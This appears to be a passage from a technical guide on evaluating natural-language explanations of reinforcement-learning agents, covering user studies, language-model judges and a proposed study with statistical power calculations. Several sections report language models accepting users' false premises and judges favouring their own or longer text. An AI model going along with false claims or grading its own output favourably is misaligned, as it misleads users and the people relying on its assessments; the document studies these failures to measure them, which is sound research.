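Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process. They compare these explanations to the rough ideas people form about pets, which are useful without being accurate. Such explanations are enough for someone who needs to predict what the robot will do next. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs evidence from inside it, such as the learned value for each type of reward. The engineer should then check that changing those values changes what the robot does.

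## What ratings by people and by language models can show

The checks described so far compare an explanation with the task or with the agent's behaviour, but they do not test whether a user can follow it. "The fall component alone forms the minimal sufficient explanation" is a correct answer to "why not ICE?", but most people who work near the robot could not use it.

An explanation that nobody understands is useless, however accurate it is. The best argument for ratings is that developers can learn only from readers which words a particular reader will understand, because neither the MDP nor the agent contains that information.

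What they find out depends on what they ask:

| Rating | Typical question | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the explanation easy to follow? | the reader could follow the text |
| Satisfaction | Does it answer your question? | the reader feels no need to ask more |
| Trust | Do you trust the robot? | the reader thinks well of the robot, for whatever reason |
| Correctness | Is the explanation right? | it fits what the reader knows or assumes |

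A false explanation can score well on all four ratings. Even the correctness rating measures only plausibility if the rater doesn't know how often the robot falls. Besides asking people to rate usefulness, researchers can measure what people do with an explanation, for example how well they predict the agent's next action.

### When a "why not" answer helps

A contrastive answer can leave out whatever the two alternatives share, so it should be easier to use than a complete answer. Two user studies tested this idea, and their results seem to conflict.

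Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's moves in a maze from a complete or a contrastive explanation. Participants had already memorized the rule followed by a character called Alice: move up in one half of the maze, move down in the other, and stay put if blocked. The complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action for every position. The contrastive explanation gave the action only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise read "same as Alice".

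Small trees had four or five end points, and large trees had nine or ten. Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions. The other 51 made predictions with both types of explanation in every combination of sizes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
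| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy were significant. The contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. Participants probably hadn't forgotten the rule, since 98% could still apply it halfway through. The contrastive trees also described only what the agent did differently from Alice, not why.

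In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied reasons for single actions. BDI agents act on beliefs, desires and intentions written by a programmer, so their reasons are known. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" lists six factors, including that a colleague with better coffee is out and that the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop. The answer to the contrastive question "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" lists only two, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random structures of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive answers were than full ones. The median contrastive answer hardly grew once the full answers exceeded about ten factors.

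Winikoff then showed 104 people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group read full answers, one read contrastive answers and one got no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly. When all participants compared the two versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive answer in two situations, preferred the full answer in two others and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

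In one of the situations where the full answer won, the contrastive answer explained why the robot turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may be what participants wanted to know.

The agents, tasks and measures differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the two studies' results are compatible. A "why not" answer seems to help when the person already has the alternative in mind and the contrast makes the answer shorter. "Why ROAD, not ICE?" meets both conditions, because the questioner has named the ice and the answer can leave out waiting. Someone who asks how the robot generally behaves at junctions is probably better served by the complete rule, "it crosses if the risk is below 1 in 15", than by "it does the same as last year's robot, except when the risk is between 5% and 6.7%".

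Winikoff's results are also a reason to be careful with trust ratings. All three groups saw the same systems do the same things, and both kinds of explanation were true. Yet in two situations, people who read full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Trust also correlated with the rater's general trust in technology, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone.

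Higher trust counted as a success in this study because the systems were trustworthy. When an agent chooses badly, a good explanation should lower the user's trust in the agent, so a study that measures trust should include some agents that choose badly.

### Comparison with experts' own accounts

Experts know more than ordinary users, so their agreement should count for more. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's accounts of agents with accounts that experts wrote. Its system, SySLLM, summarizes an agent's whole policy and doesn't answer questions about single actions. It converts recorded episodes into text, and GPT-4 Turbo uses that text to describe the agent's goals and habits. The researchers tested it on seven agents in small grid worlds and two in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft.

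For each agent, three experts watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into points and compared them, counting partial matches as half. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts confirmed 84% of its points. All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

The experts differed widely, which the averages don't show. For an agent that unlocks doors, the same SySLLM summary covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's. If the researchers had asked only one expert, the score would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

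The experts and the language model saw only the agent's behaviour. They can give the same description of the agent and both be wrong about the cause. For instance, both might write that the Pong agent follows the ball when it actually follows its opponent's paddle.

In a separate study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's summaries to video clips of important moments. Participants then used either a summary or clips to pick out the right agent from three videos, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. For one of the three agents, people with the summary were more confident in their choice but not significantly more accurate.

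### A language model as the judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for explanations of trained agents.

Their agents had learned CartPole and Lunar Lander with PPO. The explainer's prompt contained the state, the chosen action, its effects, a list of common mistakes, and feature attributions computed with integrated gradients. Seven language models wrote explanations from a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also used a search procedure in which each model criticized, rewrote and scored its own explanation over four rounds and kept the best version.

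The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models, which means training them further on examples. For each environment they used 500 explanations that o1-preview had written and people had checked, 400 for training and 100 for validation.

Experts scored explanations for 15 states per environment on two scales from 0 to 2. Soundness measures whether the explanation describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. Fidelity measures whether it mentions the inputs with the largest attributions. These are the soundness scores for Lunar Lander:

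| Model | Single prompt | Search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

In CartPole, which is simpler, all three fine-tuned models scored a perfect 2. Adding the search after fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores. The small models did poorly at search largely because they were bad at assessing their own drafts. When DeepSeek R1 did the criticism and scoring instead, Llama 3.1 8B's score in Lunar Lander rose from 1.00 to 2.00. These are all old models, and the best of them already had the maximum score on this test.

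The fidelity scores add little to the soundness scores. With a single prompt in Lunar Lander, the two differ by at most 0.03, partly because an unsound explanation automatically gets 0 for fidelity. The explainer's prompt included the attributions, so a high fidelity score shows that the model used the evidence it received, but not that the evidence was right. Neither scale measures whether another action would have been better, which is what a "why not" question is about.

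GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 then scored 198 of the Lunar Lander explanations, given the state, action, effects and attributions. The final score was the one that at least two models gave, or the highest if all three disagreed. It matched the experts' score in 76.3% of cases for soundness and 72.2% for fidelity.

Belouadah and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but the experts had given most explanations the top score. A judge that always answered "2" would have matched them in 74.7% of cases for soundness and 70.7% for fidelity. Weighted kappa is a fairer measure, since it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes near misses less than large errors. It was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. (The paper's abstract gives 0.77, which is higher than either result.)

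The judges were better at ranking the explainers, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for soundness. But they gave the top score to 18% of the unsound explanations and recognized only 1 of the 12 explanations that the experts had found partly sound. They are therefore more suitable for comparing explainers on average than for approving a single answer.

The judges made some errors by reading too literally, such as taking "corrects its right tilt" to mean the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt". They also gave full marks to vague explanations that contained a few precise, correct statements.

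### Two answers about the ice

The judges' main handicap at the junction would be missing information. Consider two answers to "why not ICE?":

- Answer A: "The ice is quicker, but one crossing in ten ends in a fall. On average, that risk costs the robot more than the detour does."
- Answer B: "The ice is usually safe, but crossing it takes longer. Rewards that arrive later count for less, so on average the robot does better on the road."

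Answer B gives the wrong cause, because a successful crossing takes one step and the road takes two. Whether a judge can detect this depends on what else is in its prompt:

| Information for the judge | Can it tell that B is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Only the two answers | No. Both are plausible. |
| The action values, 8 for ROAD and 7 for ICE | No. Both answers say that the road is worth more. |
| The table of outcomes and rewards | Yes, if it compares the number of steps. |
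| A reference answer: "The ice is faster, but the risk of a fall outweighs the road's cost and delay" | Yes. B contradicts it directly. |

A reference that contains only the better action and its value is therefore not enough. It must also include the reason.

Even the full reference answer describes only the task. To mark answer A as false for the robot that never steps on ice, the judge would also need a record of what that robot did at other levels of risk.

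### Preferences for length, detail and related models

Even with the right information, a judge may respond to features of an answer that are unrelated to its truth, such as its length. The evidence on length is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human raters on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and ten of the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. But *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on one standard set of English questions with one prompt, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of them.

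Differences between judges may explain part of the conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that three judges preferred the padded versions, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A developer can run the same test by adding an empty sentence, such as "The robot took all relevant factors into account", to a sample of explanations and checking that the scores don't rise.

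There is less evidence about detail separately from length. The clearest case is that Belouadah and colleagues' judges accepted vague explanations. People may share this weakness, since the participants surveyed by van der Waa and colleagues also preferred explanations with more information. At the junction, an answer that states the discount factor and the travel cost correctly but attributes the agent's choice to the wrong one could look better than a plain correct answer.

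Judges can also favour text from their own model family (models from the same developer). In *PRIMEAPE*, this happened in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found a modest effect for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusted for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own text higher scores. Two reasoning models in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also overrated their own answers, so reasoning doesn't remove the problem.

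The effect isn't universal, however. Of the 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed no clear bias. In the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), only one of three judges clearly favoured models from its own maker.

A preference for model-written text that all language-model judges share may matter more than a judge's preference for its own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five older models chose between product descriptions written by people and by language models. Each model chose GPT-4's description over the human one in 77% to 95% of cases, compared with 36% for human judges. Any extra preference for a model's own text was too small to detect. If models that judge explanations share this preference, they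 will underrate an expert's answer or a plain template compared with a language model's answer, whichever company made the judge.

### Making a judge's scores more reliable

A computed reference answer is the most important remedy, because it gives the judge something to check besides style. The judge must also be good at checking. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human preferences about equally well, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.47. On questions with objectively correct answers, the kappas were 0.88 for Claude and 0.28 for Llama. Developers should choose a judge by testing it on problems with known answers.

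Using a judge from another model family guards against self-preference. The AXIS researchers had Claude 3.5 grade models from other companies, whereas Suntharamoorthy and colleagues let GPT-5 grade its own explanations as well as the others. However, Belouadah and colleagues found that judges mostly stopped misreading the wording when the explanation came from their own family, and they suggest giving same-family judges more weight. Listing acceptable phrasings in the reference answer seems safer, since it addresses the misreading without encouraging favouritism. The answers can also all be rewritten in one style before judging, which reduced self-preference by a third to a half in a study cited by Žatuchin.

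Adding more judges may not help. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, majority votes of five, nine or twelve judges did no better than the best single judge. A judge's written reasons don't guarantee that its verdict is sound, because they often supported the verdict even when people disagreed with it. A consistent judge can also be biased. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when asked again, but it favoured one position so strongly that the answer shown there won about 69% of the time.

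Researchers can measure how many errors a judge misses by including deliberately false explanations. Belouadah and colleagues inserted typical mistakes into correct explanations, which raised the number of unsound ones from 38 to 95. The judges then recognized 80% of the unsound explanations, up from 66%. The inserted mistakes were probably easier to spot. If the judges scored the original 38 as before, they caught about 89% of the new ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to the more balanced test set, but the share of errors a judge catches doesn't depend on how many correct explanations surround them.

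A test with planted errors can therefore make a judge look too good. A better test uses mistakes that explainers have made and changes as little else as possible. In answer A, replacing "quicker" with "slower" creates a false statement without changing the style or length.

Finally, several people should independently score a sample of the same explanations, with the reference answer in front of them. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. If two careful raters disagree about one explanation in six, a judge that disagrees with each of them equally often may be doing as well as a person. The explanations the raters disagree about are worth reading, because they often reveal unclear scoring instructions.

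## A complete evaluation with numbers

The study proposed below combines exact grading with tests of the agent's behaviour, two existing methods that no published study appears to have applied to the same answers. It also varies how much of the MDP the prompt contains.

### Adding one piece of information at a time

The explainer answers the same questions under five conditions, each of which adds something to the prompt. For "why ROAD, not ICE?" at the original junction, the conditions look like this:

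| The prompt contains | What the explainer can conclude |
|---|---|
| The name of the task and the robot's choice | It can't tell which action is better. |
| + rewards and discount factor | It still can't tell, because the chance of a fall is missing. |
| + transition probabilities for the actions in the question | ROAD is worth 8 and ICE 7. |
| + the other available actions and their transitions | WAIT is worth 6.2, so ROAD is the best of the three. |
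| + computed action values | The same, with no arithmetic. |

The list of actions matters most for a plain "why ROAD?" question, which names no alternative. Any improvement in the last condition shows how much arithmetic errors had reduced performance.

In half of the decision problems, the action that looks risky should be the better one. Otherwise an explainer could score well by always recommending caution, knowing only the name of the task. This is a realistic concern because the models tested by Lu and colleagues were too cautious near the goal, no matter how much of the agent's history the prompt contained.

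None of the five conditions provides evidence of how the robot chooses. The fullest prompt therefore needs a second version that adds a record of the robot's choices in other situations.

### Three robots

The study uses three of the robots with known causes: the optimal one, the one with the short horizon and the one with the flag shortcut. All three learn at junctions with different risks and travel costs, which they can observe. The prompt always gives the task's own discount factor, 0.9. With a junction at 20% risk added, their records would look like this:

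| Robot | Risk 10% | Risk 2% | Risk 20% | Risk 10%, flag removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | ROAD | ICE | ROAD | ROAD |
| Short horizon | ICE | ICE | ROAD | ICE |
| Shortcut | ROAD | ROAD | ROAD | ICE |

Each record is different, but a record may still fit more than one cause. The short-horizon robot stops crossing when the risk exceeds 13.3%. A robot trained with the right discount factor but a penalty of only 5 for a fall would stop at the same risk. The explainer can report that the robot accepts too much risk, but it should add that the cause could be either a discount factor that is too low or a fall penalty that is too small. A junction with a travel cost of 3 and a risk of 23% would distinguish the two robots, because the short-horizon robot would take the road there and the other would cross.

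### Four questions, one with a false premise

For a robot that took the road, the questions are:

- "Why did the robot take the road?"
- "Why didn't it cross the ice?", where the alternative is only 1 behind.
- "Why didn't it wait?", where the alternative is 1.8 behind. Other problems should include much worse alternatives.
- "Why did the robot take the road when the ice was the better choice?", which assumes something false.

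Language models often accept false assumptions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. With reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the user demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the share rose to between 37% and 70%. These models date from 2025, but the effect of wording is easy to test on newer ones. The evaluation could include a mild wording ("I think the ice was better. Is that right?") and a strong one ("Write a short report on why taking the road was a mistake").

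An explainer that objects to every question would pass a test made up only of questions with false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods better at catching false assumptions tend to do worse on ordinary questions. When they asked Gemini 3 Flash to check assumptions about cancer without outside documents, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Each false-premise question therefore needs a counterpart whose premise is true. At the junction, the same wording can serve for both if the prompt for the counterpart gives a fall probability of 0.02, because the ice is then the better choice and the explainer should accept the premise.

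*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) grades answers with a judge model, which receives the question, the false assumption, the correct information and the answer. The judge returns 1 if the answer corrects or rejects the assumption and 0 if the answer goes along with it. This evaluation can use the same rule, with the correct information taken from the exact solution.

### Changing the fall probability

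The most informative control is to change the probability of a fall to 0.02 in the explainer's prompt and leave the rest of the description unchanged, except for any computed action values, which must change too. An answer based on the prompt must now favor ICE, while one based on habit will still favor the safe road.

| Stated fall probability | Value of ICE | Value of ROAD | Answer from the prompt | Answer from habit |
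|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 | ROAD | ROAD |
| 0.08 | 7.6 | 8 | ROAD | ROAD |
| 0.02 | 9.4 | 8 | ICE | ROAD |

The middle row catches an explainer that recommends the ice whenever the risk goes down, without working out whether it has gone down enough.

An explainer might also praise the road at 0.02 because it assumes that the robot chose well. To distinguish this from a habit of caution, the researchers can ask again which action is better without revealing what the robot did. If the explainer now picks ICE, the robot's choice caused its earlier answer, but if it still picks ROAD, the cause was something else.

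This kind of control has precedents outside reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the usual rules of 11 tasks and found that language models consistently did worse. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on these details, all nine models scored significantly lower with the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points for some types of question. But their wrong answers rarely matched the correct answers for the original text, so the models weren't simply reciting. The junction study should likewise record the content of each wrong answer. If the stated risk is 0.02, the answer "ROAD, because one crossing in ten ends in a fall" uses the wrong risk, which is a different failure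 from an arithmetic mistake.

How the prompt presents the changed fact may also matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments in which a text contradicted what models had learned in training. In one, the models gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, where the contradicting text was more fluent, they followed the text 96% of the time. The altered probability should therefore appear in the same table as the original, without a comment drawing attention to it.

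### New names and a template

Another control replaces every meaningful name with a neutral label, so the question becomes "why ACT2, not ACT1?" The numbers and the right answer stay the same. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) makes this change to a block-stacking puzzle without telling the models.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, measured the effect of replacing the names in 360 planning tasks with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the normal names and 231 with random strings, while GPT-5 solved 205 and 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it still recognized four of the eight types of task from their structure. On the four types it didn't recognize, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random strings, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

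New names alone therefore don't guarantee that a task is unfamiliar. *Reasoning or Reciting?* also points out that a model may translate the new words back into familiar ones. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues, whose disguise for Lunar Lander was fairly light, call for more radical changes. So the study should also combine the new names with a changed probability.

The last control is a template that a program fills in from the reference answer: "ROAD is worth 8 and ICE 7. The risk of a fall outweighs the road's cost and delay." The template should get full marks for its statements about the task, so any marks it loses reveal mistakes in the grading. It is also a baseline for the language model. If the two score equally well, the language model's explanations are no more accurate than the template's, though the model is still useful for understanding freely worded questions.

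### Scoring one answer

Each answer gets up to five marks. Since few explanations mention a flip point, the researchers ask for it in a follow-up question.

Suppose the robot with the shortcut took the road at the original junction. The prompt contains the full MDP but no record of the robot's other choices. Asked "why ROAD, not ICE?", the explainer replies:

"The road was worth 8 and the ice 7. One ice crossing in ten ends in a fall, which reduces the average reward more than the detour does. The robot took the road because of this risk."

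Asked how low the risk would have to be for the ice to be better, it answers "below 10%".

| Item | Reference | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | ROAD is better by 1 | 1 | The answer gives both values correctly. |
| Deciding reason | The risk of a fall outweighs the cost and delay | 1 | The answer names the risk and compares it with the detour. |
| Flip point | 6.7% | 0 | At a risk of 9%, ICE would be worth 7.3, still less than ROAD. |
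| Statement about the agent | It avoids ice with a flag beside it | 0 | This robot didn't weigh the risk. |
| Admitted uncertainty | The prompt doesn't show how the robot chose | 0 | The answer presents a guess as a fact. |

If the robot had been the optimal one, the same answer would have earned the mark for the agent but not the mark for uncertainty. The explainer would have had the same evidence, so its correct answer would have been a guess.

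An answer that makes no claim about the cause scores 0 on the agent item if the prompt included a record, and is not scored on that item if it didn't. The uncertainty item likewise applies only when the evidence leaves something uncertain.

A program can grade the comparison and the flip point, allowing an error of, say, half a percentage point. A person or a language model has to grade the other items against the reference answer, and people should check a sample of the model's grades. The researchers should report each item separately, because an answer that gets the comparison wrong but makes a suitably modest statement about the robot could also score 2 out of 5.

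### How many questions

Suppose an explainer gets 17 of 20 comparisons right. The usual 95% interval, 0.85 ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.69 to just over 1, which is impossible. With 20 out of 20 it shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty left. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, therefore advise against this method for fewer than a few hundred questions. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

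( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96. For 17 out of 20, the interval is about 0.64 to 0.95, and for 20 out of 20 it is 0.84 to 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports tests in which 95% Wilson intervals from 15 right-or-wrong answers contained the true value 96% of the time. The figure was 69% for intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random.

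An explainer with 17 out of 20 could thus have a true score of 70%. To tell 85% from 70%, the study needs more questions. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a formula for comparing two proportions:

n = ( 1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The average of the two proportions is m, here 0.775. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 121 questions per condition. With 20 questions per condition, the power would be about 20%. Detecting a difference between 85% and 80% would take 906 questions per condition.

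These figures assume that each condition has its own questions. Here all conditions share the same ones, so the researchers can compare the results question by question. Chandrahas's free program for such comparisons, *evalci* (2026), includes McNemar's test, which uses only the questions answered correctly in one condition but not the other. For example, if 103 of 121 questions are answered correctly in one condition and 85 in another, with 24 correct only in the better condition and 6 only in the worse one, the p-value is about 0.001. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives about 0.005. If a quarter of the questions have different results in the two conditions, about 85 questions are enough to detect the difference between 85% and 70%.

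### Repeated answers and related problems

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the study should ask each question several times and average the marks. Evan Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, for right-or-wrong answers to questions of evenly spread difficulty, asking twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times halves it. Repetition can reduce the variance by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The sample size is still the number of questions, however many times each is asked. Miller also advises against making the model less random just to steady the scores, since this changes its behaviour and can make the results vary more from question to question.

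Related questions cause a similar problem. An explainer that misunderstands one junction is likely to misunderstand others that have different numbers, so fifty such junctions are not fifty independent tests. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models in games, a similar adjustment widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1.

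A standard correction multiplies the number of problems needed by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of problems in each family and r is the correlation between results in the same family. Suppose the decision problems come in families of 11, such as 11 junctions with different numbers, and r is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3, so 121 problems from 11 families provide as much information as about 40 independent ones. Adding more problems to the same 11 families could not raise the equivalent number of independent problems above 11 / 0.2 = 55. The study would need 363 problems from 33 families to match 121 independent ones.

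Four questions about each problem, five conditions and four answers to each question give 29,040 answers from one language model, not counting the controls. The problems can rotate among the three robots. Designing 33 families would probably be the hardest part. A pilot study should first measure r, which may be smaller than assumed.

The researchers can calculate intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole families at random, as Tighidet and colleagues did with whole documents. Bowyer and colleagues found that even standard errors corrected for grouping can be too small when there are only a few families, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider set they represent. A study with five families can still report accuracy on its own questions.

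The study also needs to report results separately for each type of question. An explainer could get every "why not WAIT?" question right and every false-premise question wrong, and the average would not show this difference. The study needs enough false-premise questions to compare two conditions on that type alone.

### Deciding in advance what would count as success

The researchers should write down the reference answers, the margins for numerical answers and the main comparisons before they see any results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful precedent, a method for measuring whether technical changes that make language models cheaper to run also affect their answers. The method sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent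 effect must be noise, and includes cases with a known effect.

The junction study can do the same. Running one condition twice should show no difference, and changing 0.1 to 0.02 should reverse the template's verdict. If the researchers want to conclude that computed action values add nothing, they should set a limit, such as 5 percentage points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. A nonsignificant difference could result from too few questions.

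Limiting the number of main comparisons also helps. Chandrahas reanalyzed a ranking of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 possible pairwise comparisons.

These results would support the method or count against it:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Comparisons become much more accurate once the prompt includes the transition probabilities, and the verdict changes at 0.02 but not at 0.08 | The explainer uses the MDP. |
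| The name of the task alone works as well as the full description | The description adds nothing, or the questions are too easy to guess. |
| The explainer still prefers ROAD at 0.02 | It relies on habit or defends the robot. |
| Comparisons are right but the deciding reasons are wrong | The explainer can rank actions but not explain the ranking. |
| Scores are high for the optimal robot and low for the other two | The explainer assumes that agents choose well. |
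| The record of other choices doesn't improve statements about the robot | The answers may be correct about the task, but they are not faithful to the agent. |

For the altered probability, the researchers could require the explainer to be right at both 0.1 and 0.02 in at least 80% of problems. Guessing between the two actions would be right at both in 25% of problems. The threshold is a matter of judgement and should depend on how much harm a wrong explanation would do.

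An evaluation needs to judge an explainer's success on the task separately from its success on the agent. An explainer that passes only the task tests would be suitable for explaining which action is better, but not for finding out what is wrong with a robot.

### When no exact solution exists

For tasks too large to solve, a simulator can provide approximate reference answers. Researchers should ask only about actions whose difference in value is clearly larger than the sampling error. At a fall probability of 0.08, ICE's value is 0.4 lower than ROAD's, and it takes about 1,700 simulated crossings to reduce the standard error to half that difference. The altered-model control still works, because safer ice can't make crossing worse, whatever the exact values are. Tests of the agent's behaviour need only a simulator in which to run the agent.

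Without a simulator, the main evidence has to come from similar tasks that can be solved. Gross and Spieker suggest using results from solvable environments to indicate how far to trust the same language models elsewhere, but they warn that their own results may not carry over to larger tasks. One way to check is to build several versions of a task, from very small to the largest that a model checker can solve. If the explainer's scores fall steadily as the task grows, its score on the small version is a poor guide to its score on the real task. If they stay level, there is some reason to expect similar performance just beyond the largest version, though less for a task many times its size.
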